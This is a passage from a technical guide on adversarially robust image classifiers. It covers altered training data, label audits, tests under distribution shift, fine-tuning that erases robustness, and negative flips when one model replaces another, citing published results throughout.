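| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% / 88.07% | 46.99% / 35.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% / 62.22% | 24.30% / 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% / 55.92% | 18.54% / 12.53% |

The networks lose between 23% and 32% of their robust accuracy, while their clean accuracy rises. A developer who monitored only clean accuracy would conclude that the altered dataset was better. The same alteration lowers a standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%, so the standard network is again more fragile by clean accuracy, the measure that both kinds of model share.

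The loss of robust accuracy depends on how much of the dataset has been altered. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% with none altered. With 90% altered, it was 41.51%. Training on the unaltered 10% alone gave 30.65%, so discarding the altered images would have reduced robust accuracy further. The main risk is therefore a dataset that comes entirely from one untrusted source.

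### Raising the training budget

A larger training budget restores robustness because the training attack can then reverse the strengthened features. In the example, the alteration of 0.06 raises the weak features' mean from 0.03 to 0.09. A training budget of 0.09 cancels that mean, so the weak features don't help the model during training.

If alterations to the training images and attacks at test time have the same limit ε, a training budget of 2ε is enough for any data. The original image is at most ε from its altered version, and an attacker can move it at most ε further, so every attacked version of the original is within 2ε of the altered image. If the model is correct throughout that region, no attack within the limit can succeed.

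On CIFAR-10, the best budget for PGD training on altered data was 14/255. Compared with the usual budget, it raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 35.44% to 48.63% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.07% to 80.00%. By the break-even formula, the larger budget reduces total errors only if attackers attack more than 38% of inputs. The network trained on unaltered data with the usual budget had slightly lower robust accuracy, at 46.99%, and its clean accuracy was only about 2 points higher.

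Finding a good perturbation budget requires repeating adversarial training several times, and a larger budget may require more training examples. Too large a budget also makes the model excessively invariant, although a budget of 14 brightness steps is still well below 27, which is half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes.

### Checks on a new dataset

A label audit can begin with the examples that an adversarially trained network gets wrong.

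1. Train a robust network on the new data and list the training examples it misclassifies without an attack.
2. Add the examples that an early checkpoint misclassified, since networks tend to fit wrong labels late.
3. Have people check the listed labels, correct the wrong ones and keep unusual examples whose labels are right.
4. Have people check a random sample of the remaining examples to estimate how many wrong labels the list missed.

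The random sample is necessary because a list can be almost free of false alarms and still miss most of the errors. In the MNIST experiment, 99.7% of the listed images had wrong labels, but the list contained only about 12% of all the wrong labels. If people check 1,000 random examples and find 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 3%.

Images can be altered even when their labels are correct, so the developer needs test images from an independent, trusted source. If the supplier has altered the test images in the same way as the training images, the features strengthened by the alteration will withstand the attack during testing, and robust accuracy will look higher than it is. A model that does well under attack on the supplier's test images but much worse on trusted ones may have learned from altered data, although an ordinary difference between the two sources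 could have the same effect. To help tell these apart, the developer can retrain the model with a larger attack budget and test it on the trusted images at the original budget. If robust accuracy rises sharply, alteration becomes more likely.

After each change to preprocessing, such as a new exposure correction, the developer should train a standard and a robust model on both the old and new versions of the data and compare their clean and robust accuracy. The attack should alter the image at the stage where a real attacker could, then run it through every later processing step, with a smooth substitute for any rounding.

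Learning curves show whether collecting more data is likely to help. To produce them, the developer trains on increasing shares of the dataset and measures standard and robust accuracy on the same test images each time. The follow-up by Tao and colleagues includes results for unaltered subsets of CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
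|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 63.90% | 30.65% |
| 10,000 | 70.99% | 37.99% |
| 20,000 | 77.11% | 44.95% |
| 40,000 | 81.60% | 49.78% |
| 50,000 | 82.17% | 50.63% |

Doubling the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 images adds 7.3 points of robust accuracy, and doubling it from 20,000 to 40,000 adds 4.8. Robust accuracy is still rising at the largest size tested, so more images would probably help. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 images on most versions of MNIST.

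The developer should also plot the robust accuracy of a standard model trained on the same subsets. If the adversarially trained model has lower robust accuracy than the standard model when both use the full dataset, as in the experiments with masks and lighting, adversarial training is reducing robustness and the developer needs more data or a different defence. If clean accuracy falls as the training set grows, the perturbation budget is probably too large for the task.

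## Testing a robust model on data unlike its training data

A robust model that does well on its own test set may do much worse on images from a new camera, a new hospital or a foggy day. Its clean accuracy may fall further than a standard model's, and its resistance to attack may not carry over to the new images. Only the fall in clean accuracy allows a fair comparison with a standard model.

### Comparing models that start from different accuracies

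Robust models usually start with lower clean accuracy, so a similar drop in percentage points can be a larger share of their accuracy. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained standard and robust networks on images from several sources and tested them on a source left out of training. One of their datasets, TerraIncognita, contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at different locations. At a new location, the standard network's clean accuracy fell 42.6 points, from 86.72% to 44.10%, and the PGD-trained robust network's fell 44.1 points, from 71.62% to 27.53%. The standard network therefore kept 51% of its accuracy, while the robust one kept only 38%.

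*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) also measures robustness to shift by dividing shifted accuracy by original accuracy. The next table gives this ratio for all five datasets that Alhamoud's group used. The robust networks trained on a mix of unaltered and attacked images, with a small attack budget of 2/255.

| Dataset | Standard, original / new source | Share kept | PGD-trained, original / new source | Share kept |
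|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 94.69% / 80.24% | 85% | 92.83% / 75.29% | 81% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 77.08% / 58.88% | 76% | 72.04% / 52.19% | 72% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 84.34% / 74.55% | 88% | 79.70% / 69.15% | 87% |
| TerraIncognita | 86.72% / 44.10% | 51% | 71.62% / 27.53% | 38% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images, new hospital) | 97.48% / 93.56% | 96% | 95.31% / 91.41% | 96% |

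The robust network is clearly more fragile on TerraIncognita and somewhat more fragile on PACS and OfficeHome. On VLCS the difference is within the variation between training runs, and at the new hospital there is no difference. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that images from different hospitals differ in ways that resemble small pixel changes, which adversarial training prepares a network for.

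### Changed backgrounds and viewpoints

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compares 20 robust ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same architectures on two shifted datasets. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects, taken by people in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

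Robust and standard networks kept about the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but robust networks kept a smaller fraction on ObjectNet. The robust networks' lower accuracy on ImageNet can therefore explain their results on ImageNet-C but not on ObjectNet.

Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious cues. These are features, such as the water behind a duck, that help predict the label in the training data but do not determine it. Noise and blur degrade both the duck and the water, whereas in ObjectNet the background no longer helps predict the object. But ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so results on it cannot establish that backgrounds are responsible.

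A more direct test uses ImageNet-9, a dataset of composite images in which objects appear on new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other, from an image of a random class. Accuracy was lower with random backgrounds, by 9.7% in relative terms for a standard 50-layer network and by 18.9% for a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Measured in percentage points, the drop was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones.

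Tests on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds, gave a similar result. In 95% of the training images, the bird appears on a matching background. Moayeri's group retrained only the last layer of each network on these images, then compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All of the ℓ2-trained networks and 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network.

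### Why an attacker makes spurious cues attractive

Moayeri and colleagues explain these results with a linear regression model in which an attacker can move each prediction by up to

ε × ‖θ‖_q

where θ is the vector of weights. For an ℓ2 budget, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of θ. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose the correct answer is x₁, a core feature with variance 1. In the training data, a spurious feature x₂ equals x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Standard training gives the weights (1, 0), which make no errors on unaltered data. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm can move every prediction by 0.5, so the mean squared error under attack is 0.25.

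The weights (0.5, 0.5) have a length of only 0.71, so the attacker can move predictions by at most 0.35. Even with the small errors that x₂ introduces, the mean squared error under attack falls to 0.16. Adversarial training therefore leads to weights that use the spurious feature. If x₂ then becomes unrelated to x₁ in new data, the mean squared error of these weights on unaltered inputs rises from 0.0025 to about 0.5, while the error of the weights (1, 0) remains zero.

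An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by 0.5 at once, so spreading the weights would raise the error under attack from 0.25 to 0.29, and adversarial training would keep the weights (1, 0). But if the values of x₂ were three times as large, the weights (0, 1/3) would make almost the same predictions as x₁, and the attacker could shift them by only 0.17. The error under attack would then fall to 0.06. An ℓ∞ budget therefore encourages a model to use a spurious cue only if changing that cue takes a larger perturbation than changing the core feature.

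This theory fits the stronger effect of ℓ2 training, but it assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot explain why ℓ∞ training made some networks less dependent on backgrounds than standard training did.

### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious cue

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. They train a linear classifier on unaltered data and use it to attack the training examples once. Then they train a second classifier on the attacked examples and test it on data in which a spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

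A rough calculation shows why the outcome can go either way. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The spurious feature averages 1.2 toward the correct label in 75% of examples and 1.2 toward the wrong label in the rest, so its average signal is 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.6. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 lowers the core signal from 1 to 0.7 and the spurious signal from 0.6 to 0.3. The spurious feature loses half its signal and the core feature less than a third, so the second classifier is likely to rely more on the core feature.

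If the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, its average signal is 1.08. The same attack removes 28% of this signal and 30% of the core signal, so the advantage shifts slightly to the spurious feature. A stronger core feature, with an average signal of 1.5, would lose only 20% and regain the advantage.

The results of the full analysis are similar. When the spurious correlation was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the shifted data under a wide range of conditions. When it was severe, they helped if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious feature did. ℓ2 perturbations did not reliably improve accuracy.

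Training with a new attack at every step gave similar results, but all the experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features. Developers cannot yet use these conditions to predict the effects of adversarial training, because it is hard to measure how well the core and spurious features of a photograph separate the classes.

A spurious cue can also make a model look more robust than it will be in use. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that usually matched the class, then trained standard networks on them. The networks were more accurate under attack when the link between tint and class was stronger, as long as the test images had the same link. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, and an attacker who could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 could undo only an eighth of that. Robust accuracy measured on images with the training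 set's backgrounds or lighting may therefore depend partly on cues that are missing from other images.

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

The ImageNet-C comparison by Moayeri's group covered noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather, which includes fog, one of the corruptions that robust models handle badly. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared a standard and a robust network of the same architecture on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives each network's accuracy averaged over five levels of severity and, in brackets, that average as a share of its accuracy on clean images.

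| Test images | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% (70%) | 82.75% (95%) |
| Glass blur | 56.77% (59%) | 80.17% (92%) |
| Changed contrast | 82.25% (85%) | 77.00% (88%) |
| Fog | 89.97% (93%) | 72.63% (83%) |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28% (80%) | 80.95% (93%) |

Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions on which the robust network kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the standard network did. Its lower accuracy on contrast changes reflects its lower accuracy on clean images, at least on average. But averaging over severities can hide a loss at the highest severity. Yin and colleagues cite earlier results in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

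The choice of measure can reverse the overall ranking. Mean corruption error, a common score, divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averages the results. The robust network has higher average accuracy than the standard network but a worse score, 108 against 100 (lower is better). On brightened images, the robust network has an error rate of 13% and the standard one 5%, so this easy corruption counts heavily against the robust network.

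Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the spatial frequencies that each corruption changes. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high frequencies describe fine detail. Relative to what natural images contain, noise changes the high frequencies far more than fog and contrast do. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies and more dependent on low ones.

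Researchers tested this explanation by adding noise of a fixed total size to different frequency bands. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the robust one when the noise affected only the lowest frequencies, but the robust network did far better when the noise affected high frequencies.

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Yin's group trained another network on images with added random noise that had the same frequency profile as fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the standard network. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the content of natural images. Excessive invariance may also contribute, because low contrast shrinks the differences between classes while the robust model still responds little to small changes.

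Training on a varied mixture of image transformations avoided most of these losses. A network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of this kind, had 86% average accuracy on the corrupted images and 95% on fog. However, this network had no adversarial training, so it probably would not resist deliberate attacks.

### Reliance on a few pixels

A robust model may also fail when something covers a small but important part of the image. In *Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* (2023), Duan, Chen and colleagues found that a few features dominate the predictions of ℓ∞-trained networks. Covering these features or replacing them with noise easily made the networks fail.

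A linear classifier shows how such dependence can arise. Suppose 4 pixels each contribute 0.5 to the correct score, and 100 weaker pixels each contribute 0.05. A standard classifier that gives every pixel a weight of 1 has a score of 7. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower the score by 10.4, which reverses the prediction.

A robust classifier ignores the weak pixels, as in the task from Tsipras and colleagues. Its score is only 2, but the attacker can lower it by at most 0.4. If a sticker covers the 4 strong pixels, the robust classifier has no information left, while the standard classifier still has a score of 5.

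A follow-up, *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023), also treats ℓ∞-trained networks as more vulnerable than standard ones to these disturbances. It proposes using input gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss, to make a network rely on more of the image. Dirt on a lens or an object in front of the camera could cause the same failure without an attacker.

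### Whether robust accuracy carries over

Robust accuracy on new data depends on how many images the model classifies correctly and how many of those answers stay correct under attack. The next table separates these two factors for the PGD-trained networks in the Alhamoud group's experiments. The attack is AutoAttack at 2/255, and the last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy on the same images.

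| Dataset | Robust accuracy, original / new source | Correct answers that survive attack, original / new source |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.00% / 56.69% | 82% / 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.32% / 34.03% | 73% / 65% |
| VLCS | 58.76% / 47.12% | 74% / 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.85% / 3.96% | 74% / 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 83.33% / 61.04% | 87% / 67% |

Alhamoud and colleagues' conclusion that robustness generalizes to new sources is fair for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, but almost all of the robustness disappears on TerraIncognita. At the new hospital, clean accuracy falls by 4 points and robust accuracy by 22, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would miss the larger drop.

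Certified robustness from randomized smoothing also carried over in part. The average certified radius for pixel changes fell by only about 6% on the new PACS source, but certified accuracy fell four times as much at the new hospital as it did on PACS. Visual similarity did not predict the loss. Photographs differed most from the other kinds of PACS images by a standard measure of visual distance, yet certified robustness to shifting and scaling carried over to them best.

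Much larger comparisons also find that robust accuracy on original and shifted data rises together. Croce and colleagues found a positive correlation across several shifted versions of CIFAR-10. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models, most of them trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, on new image collections and 15 kinds of corruption. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, 20 for ℓ2-trained ones and 27 for ImageNet models. (The paper's abstract-level summary of 18, 31 and 24 points also averages in attacks the models were not trained to resist.)

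For ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, a straight line predicts robust accuracy on shifted data well:

new image collections: 0.64 × original robust accuracy − 6.3

corrupted images: 0.79 × original robust accuracy − 4.2

A model with 60% robust accuracy on the original test set should have about 32% on newly collected test sets and 43% on corrupted images. Each 10-point gain on the original test set adds about 6 points on the new sets and 8 on corrupted images. Li and colleagues extend a line fitted to tested models to predict that current methods cannot exceed 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. This prediction assumes the relationship stays linear far beyond those models.

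More robust models reportedly lose more robustness when the data shift, but this depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 70.76% to 44.49% on shifted images, a loss of 26 points, while a much weaker model's fell from 43.33% to 25.35%, a loss of 18. Proportionally, the stronger model lost slightly less, keeping 63% of its robust accuracy compared with 59% for the weaker one.

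The line is less useful for choosing among the best models, because the correlation among them weakens for noise, fog, contrast and one collection of artistic renderings. One network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9. Some models trained with AutoAugment had the same problem to a lesser degree, so adding AutoAugment to adversarial training may protect against fog but reduce robust accuracy under noise.

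### Running the tests

A developer can test both kinds of loss before deployment.

1. Collect labelled images from the places where the model will work, and make corrupted copies of the original test images at several severities, including heavy fog and low contrast.
2. Measure a standard and a robust model on the original and shifted images, and divide each model's shifted clean accuracy by its original clean accuracy.
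3. Attack the shifted images afresh, and record robust accuracy and the share of correct answers that survive.
4. Paste objects onto backgrounds from their own class and from other classes, and compare the relative loss for the two models.
5. Cover the same random regions for both models, then cover the regions on which each model depends most.

Robust models need to be tested at several severities of data change because performance can collapse between one level and the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think Under Different Degrees of Distribution Shifts*, added increasing noise to MNIST digits. The best conventionally trained 50-layer networks had 97.4% accuracy at the fourth noise level, 84.0% at the fifth and 54.8% at the sixth. These networks had no adversarial training, but testing at several levels is also necessary for networks that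 did.

The developer should then recalculate the break-even share of attacked inputs from the models' accuracies on the shifted data, and repeat the tests if the data keep changing over years of use. For Camelyon17, the share rises from 2.6% at the original hospitals to 3.4% at the new one, so the robust model remains a reasonable choice if attacks are a real concern. For TerraIncognita, it rises from 22% to 81% at the new camera location, so the robust model makes fewer errors there than the standard one only if attackers alter more than 81% of the images.

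## Fine-tuning or replacing a robust model

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can remove almost all of a robust model's resistance to attack. Replacing the model can raise overall robust accuracy but still expose inputs that the old model protected.

### How ordinary fine-tuning erases robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on unaltered examples. That loss does not measure whether an attacker could change the model's answers, so it does not penalize the network for relying on fragile features.

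In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the strong feature's weight at 1 and gives each of the 10,000 weak features a weight of 0.005. Together, the weak features then add an average of 1.5 to the correct class's score, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the strong feature is wrong and subtracts 1, the total is still positive 84% of the time, so clean accuracy rises to 99.2%.

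An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 turns the 1.5 into −1.5. The total is then positive only 16% of the time even when the strong feature is right, and robust accuracy falls to 15%. This happens even though the strong feature's weight never changed, so training has to keep the model from relying on fragile features as well as protect the weights that made it robust.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, measured this loss in a real network. They adversarially trained a wide 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, then retrained it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It reached 89.07% clean accuracy but only 0.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Mądry's network, which has the same architecture, has 45.84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

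The same thing can happen after compression, since developers often fine-tune a pruned network to recover its accuracy. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) pruned an adversarially trained 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuned it. Robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy, and the paper reports similar results when the fine-tuning was also adversarial.

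### Keeping the robust features

The simplest way to protect robustness during fine-tuning is to retrain only the last layer and freeze the rest. The frozen layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. An attack that can hardly change the features can hardly change the scores, unless the new last layer puts large weights on the features that change most.

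Freezing the features limits how well the network can adapt to the new task. Shafahi and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, in which all layers can change but a penalty keeps the features close to the original ones:

loss on unaltered images + λ × ‖new features − original features‖

They updated only the last layer for the first half of training, then the whole network for the second half. The table shows the results of moving the robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10.

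| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With λ = 0.005, the network is as robust as with frozen features, and its clean accuracy is 7.3 points higher. Its clean accuracy is 9.72 points lower than the almost unpenalized network's, but its robust accuracy is 17.00 points higher. By the break-even formula, it makes fewer total errors than that network only if attackers alter more than 36% of inputs. The penalty compares features only on unaltered images, so it doesn't guarantee that they stay stable under attack.

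Even the best result in the table is far below the 45.84% from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself. A gap also remains with a larger source dataset. A robust ImageNet network whose last layer Shafahi's group retrained on CIFAR-10 reached 88.33% clean and 22.66% robust accuracy at a budget of 5/255, while adversarial training of the same architecture on CIFAR-10 gave 53.11% robust accuracy. Retraining the last layer is most useful when the new task has very few images per class. It gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning in that case, but fine-tuning became more robust as the number of images grew.

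If the task stays the same, further training on unaltered images can slightly improve a robust model. With λ = 0.0001, the clean accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network rose from 87.25% to 87.81%, and its robust accuracy rose from 45.84% to 46.54%.

However, freezing the features does not always preserve robustness. Shafahi and colleagues found no loss of robustness when they retrained the last layers of their robust networks on unaltered images from the original dataset. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) also kept the features fixed and retrained the last layer on unaltered images, but found that clean accuracy rose while robustness fell by more. It attributes this to fragile combinations of features that robust networks also contain and that the new last layer can select.

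A fine-tuned network can also look robust when it isn't. Shafahi's group added five layers on top of a standard ImageNet network's features and trained them on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was 6.61% under a PGD attack using cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under an attack using a different loss. The added layers had fitted the training data so closely that the cross-entropy gradient probably vanished. Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack because of this kind of failure.

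### Which weights to fine-tune

Developers often fine-tune only a small share of a large network's weights to save memory. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies on a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them through attention layers. The strategies were all applied to a standard model trained on 14 million images, so the results measure how much robustness each one produces rather than how much trained robustness it preserves.

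Two of the strategies are full fine-tuning and training only the last layer. BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to the attention weights. Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable modules into the network, and Compacter's modules have fewer trainable values. (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the network's internal signals.

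On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, most strategies reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy, measured with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, rose to about 25% after 400 updates and then fell to about 10%. The early rise is expected because robust accuracy counts only correctly classified images, and the network classifies few images correctly at first. The later fall is consistent with the network gaining its last points of clean accuracy from fragile features.

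To compare strategies, Li and colleagues recorded clean and robust accuracy throughout fine-tuning and kept the points that no other point beat on both measures. The area under the resulting curve is larger when a strategy offers better combinations of the two accuracies.

| Strategy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
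| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Last layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit has the largest area on the two simpler datasets, at 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter has the largest area on the other three, at 24% above the average on Caltech-256, 34.6% on birds and 57.5% on dogs. (The paper's text assigns some of these percentages to the wrong datasets.) Li and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need changes in or around the attention layers. But Compacter leads BitFit by only 0.01 on each of those tasks, the smallest difference the rounded figures can show, while BitFit leads by 0.12 on CIFAR-10. BitFit therefore looks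 like the better first choice for any of these tasks.

Training only the last layer preserved robustness in Shafahi's experiments, which started from robust models. It does badly here because a standard model's frozen features have no trained robustness to preserve.

The sixth dataset, DomainNet, contains images in six styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on the new styles rose and then levelled off, but did not fall steeply as robust accuracy did. Full fine-tuning did best, at 73%, and training only the last layer did worst, at 61%. A fine-tuning strategy chosen for resistance to attack may therefore not be the best for shifted data.

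### Adversarial fine-tuning of a few weights

Adversarial fine-tuning attacks each new example during training, so it trains the model for robustness directly. It also lets a developer start from a standard model, which is much easier to find than a robust one. But *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that starting from a standard model often works poorly, even when the allowed perturbations are small. The network takes much longer to adapt to the new task than in ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy can end up close to random guessing.

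Starting from a pretrained network can make it possible to train with attacks that need less compute. Single-step attacks failed when Mądry's group trained networks from scratch. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 with a single-step attack came within 1 point of the robust accuracy from multi-step PGD at perturbation budgets up to 8/255, and within 3.2 points at 12/255. Training could still collapse at larger budgets.

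*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) presents SAFT, a three-step method for adversarial fine-tuning that changes fewer weights.

1. Run adversarial training for one pass through the data and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Select the 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers with the largest totals.
3. Run adversarial fine-tuning, updating only those weights and leaving the rest at their pretrained values.

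The method relies on the finding that a small share of the weights receives most of the adversarial gradient. In a vision transformer with 85 million weights, the top 5% received 67.7% of it. Setting these weights to zero in an adversarially fine-tuned network lowered robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% to zero lowered robust accuracy only to 39.48% and clean accuracy to 81.83%.

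The table compares SAFT with full adversarial fine-tuning and with LoRA, each starting from a standard model with 0% robust accuracy. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
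| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

SAFT has higher robust accuracy than LoRA in every row, and the difference is largest on Tiny-ImageNet. It matches the robust accuracy of fine-tuning all weights on the first network but is 2.1 and 2.7 points lower on the next two. Its clean accuracy is also 1.5 to 5 points lower. None of these networks is especially robust by current standards, since 18-layer networks adversarially trained from scratch have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

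The choice of weights matters. When Wang's group selected 5% at random, the fine-tuned network had only 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Selecting weights by their gradients on unaltered images gave 54.33% and 25.36%, while SAFT gave 82.55% and 44.41%. But the best weights change during training, and SAFT never updates its selection. After ten passes, only 56% of the weights it originally selected would still have qualified.

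SAFT reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 gigabytes but did not shorten training, because it still computes every gradient. These experiments add robustness to standard models, so they do not test whether restricting updates to a few weights would protect a model that is already robust.

### Negative flips

Replacing a model avoids forgetting, but the new model will make different mistakes. These can include negative flips, which are clean examples that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. There can also be robust negative flips, which are examples on which no attack within the budget succeeded against the old model but one succeeds against the new model.

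Suppose a developer tests both models on 1,000 inputs, and robust accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. The old model withstood attack on 600 inputs. The new model withstands it on 90 inputs where the old one failed, and fails on 40 where the old one held:

600 + 90 − 40 = 650

So 4% of all inputs are newly vulnerable, or 6.7% of those that used to be safe. These figures cannot be calculated from the two accuracies alone. With 1,000 inputs, an increase from 60% to 65% could mean anything from no losses and 50 gains to 350 losses and 400 gains.

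*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) showed that negative flips occur even when nobody deliberately changes the model. Two standard 152-layer ImageNet networks that differed only in their starting weights had the same accuracy, 78.3%, but differed on 10.4% of images. If each network alone is correct on half of those images, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of all images. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with the 152-layer network still caused negative flips on about 3%.

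One way to reduce negative flips is to add a penalty to the ordinary loss that keeps the new model's output scores close to the old model's. The penalty has a weight α on every training example and an extra weight β on those the old model got right, so the new model copies the old one mainly where the old one was correct. In a test with two training runs of the same architecture on ImageNet, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Using ensembles for both the old and the new model reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but required running many networks for each prediction.

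### Flips between robust models

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) compared seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, counting the images that gained or lost protection when one model replaced another. They generated new attacks against each model, using 2,000 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of images became vulnerable. In the worst case, 7.2% of images gained protection and 6.3% lost it, so robust accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, from 58.45% to 59.35%.

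These newly vulnerable images would be easy to miss in ordinary use, because the new model still classifies almost all of them correctly when nobody attacks them.

The results do not show that robust models suffer more negative flips on clean data than standard ones. Error rates limit how many flips are possible, so Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent:

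relative flip rate = flip rate / (old model's accuracy × new model's error rate)

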